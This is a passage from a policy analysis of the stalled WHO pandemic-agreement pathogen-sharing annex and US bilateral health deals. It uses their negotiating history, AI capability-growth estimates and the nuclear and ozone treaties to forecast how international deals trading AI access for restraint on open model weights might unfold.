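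The EU and other industrialised countries object most strongly to when the duties would begin. Buder reports that they don't want a full set of contractual duties to apply from the earliest stages of research, regardless of who the user is or whether the work leads to a product. A university laboratory studying how a new virus enters human cells, for example, has to combine the virus's genetic data with data on human proteins. A scientist at Germany's Leibniz Institute told NPR, in a report republished by KBIA, that separating some of this data from the rest would create "a huge amount of friction". Most such projects will never produce anything to share. Industrialised countries' other concerns, about small companies and about users leaving the system, also came up in the debate over sequence data.

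The EU opposes a fixed contract that everyone must sign before getting access, but its own Hybrid Model includes legally binding contracts with WHO. Cullinan's description of the EU as opposed to standard contracts with manufacturers is accurate only for the fixed kind. The two sides disagree less about whether contracts should exist than about who must sign them, how early, and how much of the wording should be the same for everyone.

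Zampetti calls the developing countries' demands a "transactional approach" that is unlikely to produce good results. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity in September, replied that there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know what each side had committed to. Indonesia seems to have the better argument, because industrialised countries want precise commitments too. Many have proposed that a country notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential.

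Drug companies want fast access with as few conditions as possible, and they cite the early publication of the coronavirus sequence as their model. "It worked incredibly well," David Reddy, who heads the industry federation IFPMA, told NPR. He was referring to how quickly scientists could start work on a vaccine, and he is right about that, but developing countries remember how long they waited for doses.

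### What "equal footing" requires

Under Article 12, countries must share pathogens and benefits must be shared in return, "on an equal footing". Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars" and said neither could come at the other's expense (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

The phrase could mean that both duties have the same legal force, that they begin at the same time, or that nobody gets a pathogen before promising something for it. The EU could accept the first meaning, and perhaps the second, without accepting the third.

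The South Centre's criticism of the March draft is mainly about legal force. The draft would have legally required states to share pathogens, but not to make companies in their territory sign contracts with WHO or to enforce those contracts. Article 12 also adjusts manufacturers' obligations to each manufacturer's nature and capacity, but the draft made no similar allowance for a poor country with few laboratories.

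An earlier draft also included, in brackets, a minimum number or share of manufacturers that would have to join before countries' duties began. The March draft dropped it. Without that minimum, if sixty countries ratified the agreement before any large manufacturer had signed a contract, those countries would have to start sharing pathogens at once, while the companies could wait to see whether they ever needed to join.

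A threshold would prevent this, but it would also give manufacturers some power to block the system from starting. If the annex required companies with 80 per cent of world vaccine production to sign, a few large ones could block it by staying out. A threshold of 40 per cent would be much harder to block but would leave WHO with a smaller supply at the start. Governments could raise the threshold later, or let the duty to share grow as more companies signed.

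The September meeting showed how closely each side's duties depend on the other's. According to Ramakrishnan, negotiators largely agreed that a country that detects a pathogen should assess the risk, notify WHO, make samples and sequences available through designated institutions, and attach identifiers to them. They also deleted the note about possibly excluding influenza, but the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential is still open to further consultation.

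But they couldn't agree on whether any of these steps should be legally required. Some industrialised countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency, but would not promise vaccines or medicines for one. A delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that as long as those countries refused contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share". The delegate's position follows from putting access and benefits on an equal footing, since it is hard to explain why an outbreak serious enough to require countries to share pathogens would not also require others to help them.

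Countries also disagree about when to report a new pathogen. The EU reportedly worries that a country could find a dangerous one and keep quiet because nobody was ill yet. Other countries want to assess the risk before notifying anyone, because scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations that pose no immediate threat to people. This dispute is more about surveillance than vaccines, so a better offer from manufacturers wouldn't settle it by itself.

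### The contract clause of May 2026

When the Assembly extended the talks, developing countries secured a new instruction that the working group develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Japan, Switzerland and the EU tried to keep contracts out of the decision, according to Third World Network. Some other industrialised countries offered to work on standard or model clauses instead. Developing countries wanted the whole contract attached to the annex, as the PIP Framework's contract is attached to the Framework.

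As Buder points out, the clause makes it harder to end up with an annex based on voluntary promises. But it leaves open whether the annex must contain a complete contract or only minimum terms for WHO's negotiations with each company. Both sides can find support in the wording, since "develop" suggests that governments will write the contracts themselves, while "to be negotiated" suggests that companies will still have a say. The clause also doesn't specify when a company must sign, which divides the two sides most.

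Developing countries have good reason to care about this, because the terms of the influenza contracts vary and some may excuse a company from delivering in a pandemic. A complete contract in the annex would prevent most of these problems, although governments would need longer to write it and it might not suit some companies.

### The American alternative

The United States left WHO in January 2026 and takes no part in the talks. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but the agreement would not require the US government to make them sign or to allow exports of their products.

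Meanwhile, the US has been offering health funding through its own agreements with individual countries since December 2025. It had signed 36 by 8 October 2026, according to a State Department release in allAfrica's *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership*. Not all of these cover pathogens, but the Associated Press found that at least nine African countries had agreed to share health data and specimens.

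*Zambia says it will sign $3.6 billion US health deal*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, describes the terms of the US health agreements. A country must send specimens and data within five days of an American request. The US may pass them to up to ten American organisations outside government, which the agreements don't name, to develop tests and treatments. The country isn't guaranteed those products, would have to pay for them, and would come "behind the U.S. government's domestic need".

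These terms are worse for the provider country than Article 12 on almost every point about vaccines. But the country also gets money for its clinics and health workers now, whether or not a pandemic comes. A health minister who has just lost other American aid may find this money more useful than a share of vaccines that might not exist for twenty years.

Several governments have nevertheless refused. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) gives the dates of some refusals. It comes from China's state news agency, which has an obvious interest in American setbacks, but the Associated Press confirms the main facts.

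| Country | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Signed in December 2025 | Opponents sued, and the High Court suspended the deal. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026, with a final ruling due at the end of October. |
| Zimbabwe | Refused in February 2026, partly over specimens and data | The US announced in September that it had ended all health aid. |
| Ghana | Refused in April, reportedly over access to citizens' health records | It was not among the 36 signatories in October. |
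| Namibia | Rejected some of the clauses, according to local media | The US announced in September that it would phase out funding for HIV programmes. Neither government publicly linked the two. |
| Zambia | Held out over specimens and data | The US removed the clauses, and Zambia signed in October. |

Ghana's dispute was mainly about patient records, so it is weak evidence of the value of viruses. Zambia is a better test. Its health minister said the government would share no specimens with the US under the agreement, which still includes $1.52 billion in American funding over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026). A government that needs the money can therefore sometimes get it without giving up its pathogens, but Zimbabwe's experience will make others hesitate to try.

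These agreements weaken the PABS system mainly by giving American companies another source of pathogens. Morich also reports a concern that countries dependent on American aid will feel less free to share data with regional or WHO networks.

### Competing explanations for the delay

The most common explanation is the memory of COVID-19. Namibia told the Assembly in May 2026 that developing countries had buried their dead while vaccines sat unused in warehouses elsewhere, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. Suerie Moon told NPR that countries in the global south now want "ironclad guarantees" that they will get vaccines and medicines in return for sharing.

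That memory makes it harder for them to accept another promise of goodwill, and it helps explain the strength of their demands. It explains the deadlock less well. Indonesia was asking for similar guarantees in 2007, long before COVID-19, and the memory doesn't explain why industrialised countries resist contracts that would put into practice a share they have already accepted in principle.

A second possibility, supported by a lot of evidence, is that negotiators left the hardest questions to the end. They adopted the main agreement without settling how companies would join the PABS system, and by January 2026 they had barely discussed how to pay for it. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026) adds that the main agreement contains no firm commitments on sharing patents, technology and know-how. Developing countries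 have therefore brought those demands into the annex negotiations, which leaves less time for the other issues.

Postponement may also have made bargaining harder. While the whole agreement was open, a government could make concessions on pathogens in return for something it wanted on another issue, such as disease surveillance. After May 2025 the rest of the text was fixed, so governments had much less left to trade.

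Procedure has slowed the talks too. Negotiators work by consensus, so any delegation can put its preferred wording back into a draft, and the text grew from seven pages to 37 as a result. Consensus is partly a choice, because WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt an agreement by a two-thirds vote. But if every member voted, that would take about 130 votes, many more than the two groups have. Even if the two groups won, the losing countries could decline to ratify, which would keep many of the manufacturers outside the system and leave the vaccines unsecured.

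The companies that would have to sign the contracts aren't parties to the talks. In November 2025 the working group withdrew an earlier decision to let outside observers watch, and from January 2026 observers could take part only online. Governments are therefore arguing over whether companies would accept a given royalty or licence, and they have no easy way to find out. Consulting manufacturers privately on draft contracts could help. But companies already have influence, because European governments with large drug industries have made many of the industry's arguments for it. Companies also have reason to exaggerate how quickly they would walk away from a deal.

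Sceptics of the agreement instead see the delay as evidence that poorer countries doubt whether it is worth having. They argue that its supporters have overstated the risk of pandemics, partly because better surveillance finds more outbreaks. The World Bank and the G20 estimate the cost of pandemic preparedness at more than $31 billion a year, and the sceptics argue that this money would save more lives if governments spent it on malaria, tuberculosis, nutrition and sanitation.

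The sceptics raise a fair question about how health budgets should be spent, but they may be wrong about why the talks are stuck. Some of the negotiating record fits their account. Countries have objected to reporting viruses that threaten nobody yet, and several have asked for a short list of pathogens at first. But governments that thought the scheme was out of proportion would presumably ask for a smaller one, and the Africa Group and the Group for Equity have asked for more contracts, more money, and benefits that start earlier in an outbreak. In September 2026 heads of state and government at the UN also welcomed the agreement and called for the annex to be finished.

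American policy can't explain the original disagreement either, because the positions were already far apart in August 2025, four months before the first of the bilateral agreements. Those agreements have since weakened what the PABS system could offer, and they may make each side more doubtful that the other can deliver.

The evidence best supports the explanation about unfinished terms, especially about when companies must commit themselves. Third World Network, which supports the developing countries, names industrialised countries' reluctance to accept binding contracts at the time of access as a main reason for missing the May 2026 deadline. Its account is partisan, but the September talks support it. Delegations could agree on the steps for sharing a pathogen but not on making them compulsory, because some wouldn't accept a duty to share until they knew what they would receive. COVID-19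 made those delegations less willing to accept vague terms, and the consensus procedure let them hold out for better ones.

If this is right, better procedure will have limited effect. Negotiators could probably make more progress by setting different terms for different users. A university might register and promise to come back if its work became commercial, while a large manufacturer would sign a full contract before receiving anything. The EU would get lighter rules for early research, and developing countries would get firm commitments from the companies most likely to make the vaccines. The two sides would still have to agree on the amounts and on what happens if a university passes its results to a company that hasn't signed.

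### When AI suppliers make separate deals

A common AI access deal could lose members in much the same way. Suppose a group of states agrees not to release powerful model weights in return for guaranteed access to advanced AI. A leading developer, or its government, then offers one of those states the same access in exchange for land and electricity for a data centre, without requiring restraint. The state can accept, keep its access, and regain the freedom to publish its models. Suppliers would make their best offers to the states with the most to give, which may include those most able to build powerful models. The common deal could be left mostly with states that had nothing dangerous to release.

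Separate deals would do less harm if every supplier attached the same condition of restraint. Their governments could require this, but American and Chinese suppliers competing for the same customer would each be tempted to drop the condition, as the US dropped the specimen clauses to reach an agreement with Zambia. Dropping it would do more damage than with pathogens, because a single departure from restraint could be enough to defeat it.

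## What the pathogen record predicts for AI deals

Governments have taken at least four and a half years to turn a demand for a share of the benefits from pathogens or other genetic material into usable rules. If an AI negotiation took that long, the models available at the end would be very different from those available at the start.

### How long each bargain took

The table counts rules as working once someone could receive money, goods or a binding promise under them.

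| Case | First demand | Agreed principle | Working rules | Time from demand to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol | Before 1992, in talks on the biodiversity convention | 1992, in the convention | October 2014, when the protocol took effect | More than 22 years |
| PIP Framework | Late 2006, when Indonesia stopped sending samples | May 2007, in a World Health Assembly resolution | May 2011 | About 4½ years |
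| Sequence data | December 2016, at a biodiversity summit | December 2022 | February 2025, for a voluntary fund; other decisions due in 2028 | About 8 years |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021, when the Assembly ordered talks | May 2025 | May 2027 at the earliest, followed by sixty ratifications | At least 5 years and 5 months |

These periods don't all start from the same kind of event. The PIP Framework's starts when Indonesia stopped sharing virus samples, and the Pandemic Agreement's starts when governments set up a negotiating body. But Indonesia was already asking for vaccines in return for pathogens, which Article 12 now promises. Even if negotiators meet their 2027 deadline, the general version of that bargain will have taken more than twenty years from Indonesia's refusal.

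The delay can come in agreeing on a principle or in working out how to implement it. The Assembly accepted Indonesia's principle within about six months, then took four years to agree on contracts. For sequence data, agreeing on the principle took six years and setting up the fund took only two more, probably because a voluntary fund requires so little of companies.

Urgency has done little to speed up the negotiations. Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called on member states to complete them at the start of the November talks, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo. The talks ended two weeks later without an agreed text. In September, some delegations had told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

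### AI progress during a negotiation

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model fails more than half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who proposed this measure, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

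METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, the length of tasks that AI models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

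The Pandemic Agreement took 41 months from mandate to adoption. The number of doublings in that period depends heavily on which estimate of the doubling time is right.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 41 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6 | About 60-fold |
| 4 months | About 10 | About 1,200-fold |
| 3.6 months | About 11 | About 2,700-fold |

The first row is probably closest to what happened while diplomats were drafting the Pandemic Agreement, although progress may have sped up in 2024. The other rows are guesses about a future negotiation. After ten doublings from a working week, models could do tasks that take one person about twenty years, far longer than any task METR has timed.

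METR's measure is also biased towards work that a computer can check. The update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

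A model that fails half the time may not be much use in practice either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam estimated how long a task models could complete 80 per cent of the time, based on the work that AI companies give their own models. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict.

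OpenAI's own figures show more progress at lower success rates. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), in March agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and in October they completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months. This fits a four-month doubling time but doesn't confirm it, since a seven-month doubling time would give almost the same result.

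The pace may also change. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before publication. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI use, but Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of it.

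These doubts matter less for diplomacy than for forecasts of what AI will do in a given year. If task length doubled only once a year, it would still grow about tenfold in 41 months. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, the lag Epoch AI estimated, an open model would match the best closed model before most negotiations had finished their second or third meeting.

A deal therefore can't depend on a list of particular models, and it would need a quick way to update the definition of a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal that negotiators review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers recommended reviewing it as often as every couple of months. With a four-month doubling time, task length would grow eightfold between annual reviews.

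### Four cases that are hardly separate

The four cases involved many of the same governments, and each influenced the next. Indonesia used the biodiversity convention to justify withholding its flu samples, and that dispute affected the Nagoya talks. Developing countries then modelled their draft contracts for the PABS system on those in the PIP Framework. A pattern that appears in all four cases may therefore just reflect a habit of one group of diplomats.

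If a pattern appeared in *s* of *n* past cases, Laplace's rule of thumb puts the chance of seeing it in the next case at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Four out of four gives 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the four cases really amount to one, the chance falls to 2/3, or 67 per cent. The lower figure seems a better starting point, but even that assumes an AI deal is the same kind of case.

The times in the table probably understate how long a typical demand takes. All four demands led at least to an agreed principle, but others may have failed to get that far and left little trace.

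### Who would have to agree

WHO's roughly 190 member states negotiate the annex by consensus, whereas an agreement to keep dangerous weights private could start with only the parties able to release them.

In September 2026, the strongest open models came from Chinese companies. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported scores that Xiaomi cited from the firm Artificial Analysis, whose index combines several tests: 46.3 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. DeepSeek is another important Chinese developer of open models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed but could publish the weights. An initial agreement might therefore need only China, the US and fewer than a dozen companies.

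However, the list would grow. If governments care about a fixed level of danger, more developers will be able to reach it each year as training methods improve. A deal between two states could give governments more time, but from the start it would need terms for those who reach that level later.

The supply of chips also depends on a small group. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that supplier states control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The key chip companies are in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so Belfield's proposed chip agreement would need the active support of only a few states. He thinks the international agency behind it would more likely consist of American allies, without China. That might work for chips, but an agreement on open weights that left out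 China would not cover the leading developers of open models.

Even a small group can take years to reach a deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Iran's secret nuclear programme became public in 2002 and that the deal to limit it came thirteen years later. Only Iran and six other countries were parties to it. A small group can meet more easily, and a minor dispute is less likely to block a deal, but small size doesn't help much if the main disagreement is between the most important members.

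### Restraint that has to last

A country has finished its part of the trade once it has sent a virus abroad, but a state that refrains from publishing model weights has to decide again with every new model. If a developer there finished three leading models a year, the state would face fifteen such decisions in five years, and a new government might decide differently.

The temptation to release a strong open model would also grow while the deal was working. If nobody else had released one for two years, the first developer to do so would face little competition and could quickly become the standard choice for users who wanted to run their own systems. The access guarantee would also become more valuable, but whether its value grew as much as the temptation would depend on how much a state wanted the influence that came with supplying the standard model.

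The nuclear deal with Iran is a useful test because both sides had continuing duties. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the other countries lifted economic sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept complying for a short time after the US left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, then complied less as the sanctions tightened.

Iran broke the limits in steps, which left time for talks, but a state with a finished model could publish it on the day its access stopped. So a supplier would have to be careful about suspending access during a dispute, and an agreement might need a period in which service continued while an outside body heard the case.

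Iran also accepted limits under an interim agreement in November 2013, twenty months before negotiators finished the main text. It restricted parts of its nuclear programme in return for limited sanctions relief. A similar interim agreement would suit AI well. States could hold back new releases for six months at a time and get access for the same six months, while talks on a longer agreement continued. None of the pathogen talks had an equivalent, though Indonesia's occasional shipments of samples came fairly close.

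AI access is also easier to price. Before a pandemic, nobody knows what a vaccine will cost or whether it will work, whereas an AI developer already publishes its prices and knows what its customers use. A government could try the service before signing. Some arguments about benefits should therefore be shorter than they have been in Geneva.

But while flu vaccine makers owe doses only in a pandemic, an AI developer would have to start providing its service immediately, perhaps while it was short of computing capacity for paying customers. The developer would know the cost fairly precisely and would have good reason to argue about it.

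### What the nuclear and ozone treaties had

Two older treaties did lead many states to give something up. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help commit to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Belfield notes that Article III restricts nuclear exports if the receiving state doesn't accept inspections.

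The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-damaging chemicals and restricts trade in them with countries that have not joined. Since the early 1990s, its Multilateral Fund has covered developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes.

Neither the NPT nor the Montreal Protocol was quick from start to finish, but their final stages were much faster. In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so the NPT took longer to reach signature than the PIP Framework took to reach working rules. But the treaty's text was ready less than three years after the Assembly set out principles for it in November 1965. Governments agreed on a general duty to protect the ozone layer in March 1985 and on specific limits, in the Montreal Protocol, thirty months later.

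Both treaties advanced once the states that mattered most wanted the same limit. In August 1967 the US and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT, which would let them keep their own nuclear weapons while preventing other countries from acquiring them, as both wanted. The US also pushed for limits on ozone-damaging chemicals, as did DuPont, the largest producer, which had reason to expect a market for substitutes.

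The rules for when each treaty takes effect reflected this. The NPT needed ratification by the US, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, but they had to come from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. By contrast, any sixty countries can bring the Pandemic Agreement into force, even if none of them has a vaccine industry. An AI deal should probably follow the older treaties and take effect only once the developers of the leading models, or their governments, have joined.

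Both treaties also left difficult details for later. The identical drafts of 1967 left the article on inspections blank. Negotiators filled it in the following January, but the standard inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s. The Montreal Protocol had no fund until 1990. China and India stayed out until governments agreed on one, and donors promised to add $80 million to the initial $160 million if the two countries joined.

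This complicates the usual idea of a bargain, in which both sides settle their promises together. The first members accepted limits on ozone-damaging chemicals mainly because they wanted the limits, and the payments later brought in countries that could otherwise have undermined them. Article IV's effect is less clear. Wasil and colleagues report that international agencies offer help with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry to encourage states to take part, but we can't infer from this how many joined for that reason. West Germany and Japan could rely on American military protection, which probably mattered more to them than a promise of reactors. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted weapons badly enough to stay out.

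| | Nuclear treaty | Ozone treaty | AI deal on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| States needed at the start | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain | Those with most of the consumption | The US and China |
| Did they want the same limit? | Yes | Largely, by 1987 | Not clearly |
| What members could use instead | Nuclear power and, for allies, military protection | Other chemicals | Closed AI services |
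| Harm from one holdout | Serious, but other states don't get the weapon automatically | Limited while others comply | Possibly as great as if nobody had refrained |
| Can a state undo a breach? | Sometimes; South Africa dismantled its weapons | Yes, though the ozone layer recovers slowly | No |

AI has few producers, a condition that helped both treaties. It may also have a substitute for open release, because a Chinese company that stopped publishing weights could sell the same model as a closed service. But a ban on open release would affect the two leading states differently. The strongest American models are already closed, so their developers would have to change little, while several of China's leading companies would have to change how they compete. The US would therefore be asking China to make the main sacrifice, whereas in 1967 the two superpowers asked that of other countries.

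That could change if both governments came to see open weights as a danger to themselves. A serious attack using an open model might persuade them, or the prospect of a third country publishing a model that neither could control. Until then, trade limits would probably work less well than they did for ozone. Officials can inspect a shipment of refrigerators, but downloading a free model involves no shipment, so the penalty would have to fall on chips or unrelated goods.

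AI negotiators could also copy the Montreal Protocol's rule that lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. If members can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can decide for everyone. With a similar rule, members of an AI agreement could revise its definition of a dangerous model several times a year.

### Six predictions

All six predictions assume that governments begin serious talks on trading AI access for restraint before the end of 2030. The percentages are rough judgments that start from the 67 per cent Laplace's rule gives for a single case, adjusted for the nuclear and ozone evidence and the particular features of AI.

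1. The first deal to give a state AI access in return for restraint will have only two parties, either two governments or a government and a developer (85 per cent). The US signed 36 health agreements in about ten months while WHO's members were still arguing over the annex. Two parties can also leave out whatever they can't agree on. An agreement among three or more states that took effect first would count against this prediction.

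2. If a body open to nearly all states gets a mandate to negotiate such a deal, it will need at least four years to produce working rules (80 per cent). The quickest case in the table took four and a half years, and neither the NPT nor the Montreal Protocol clearly did better when counted from the first international talks. AI's pace could push governments to hurry, but the Ebola epidemic didn't have that effect on the pandemic talks. Working rules within four years of the mandate would prove the prediction wrong.

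3. If a group of ten or fewer states starts talks at about the same time as a near-universal body, the small group will have working rules first (70 per cent). The pathogen cases say little about this, because almost every state could take part in all of them. The main support comes from the nuclear and ozone treaties, where agreement among a few important states moved everyone else along, and Iran is a warning that small groups can also get stuck. The prediction fails if the larger body finishes first, or if the small group breaks up and the larger one succeeds.

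4. The first agreement among several governments will promise access to AI without saying how much capacity they will get, how soon or at what price (80 per cent). Governments accepted a general principle before the practical terms in all four genetic-resource cases, and the nuclear and ozone treaties followed a similar order. Counting these as three separate cases, Laplace's rule gives 4/5. AI services already have prices, which might make this prediction too confident. A first agreement with both a minimum capacity and a maximum delay would count against it.

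5. When governments do put a number on the access, it will be a target or include broad exceptions, and states will have no quick remedy if they get less (65 per cent). Article 12 speaks of "targeting" 20 per cent, and companies give to the Cali Fund only if they wish. But the influenza contracts contain firm percentages, at least on paper, and large customers already buy computing capacity under enforceable contracts. A guaranteed minimum with automatic compensation for missed service would be good evidence against the prediction.

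6. Leading AI developers will accept binding duties to serve the states that refrain only a year or more after governments adopt the main text (65 per cent). Under the Pandemic Agreement, governments adopted the 20 per cent target before they had decided which manufacturers would owe it. AI developers have even less reason to volunteer, since they don't need anything comparable to a virus sample. They might sign sooner if governments paid them or already had the power to order them to supply the service. The prediction would be wrong if even one of the three leading American developers signed an enforceable supply contract before that year was up.
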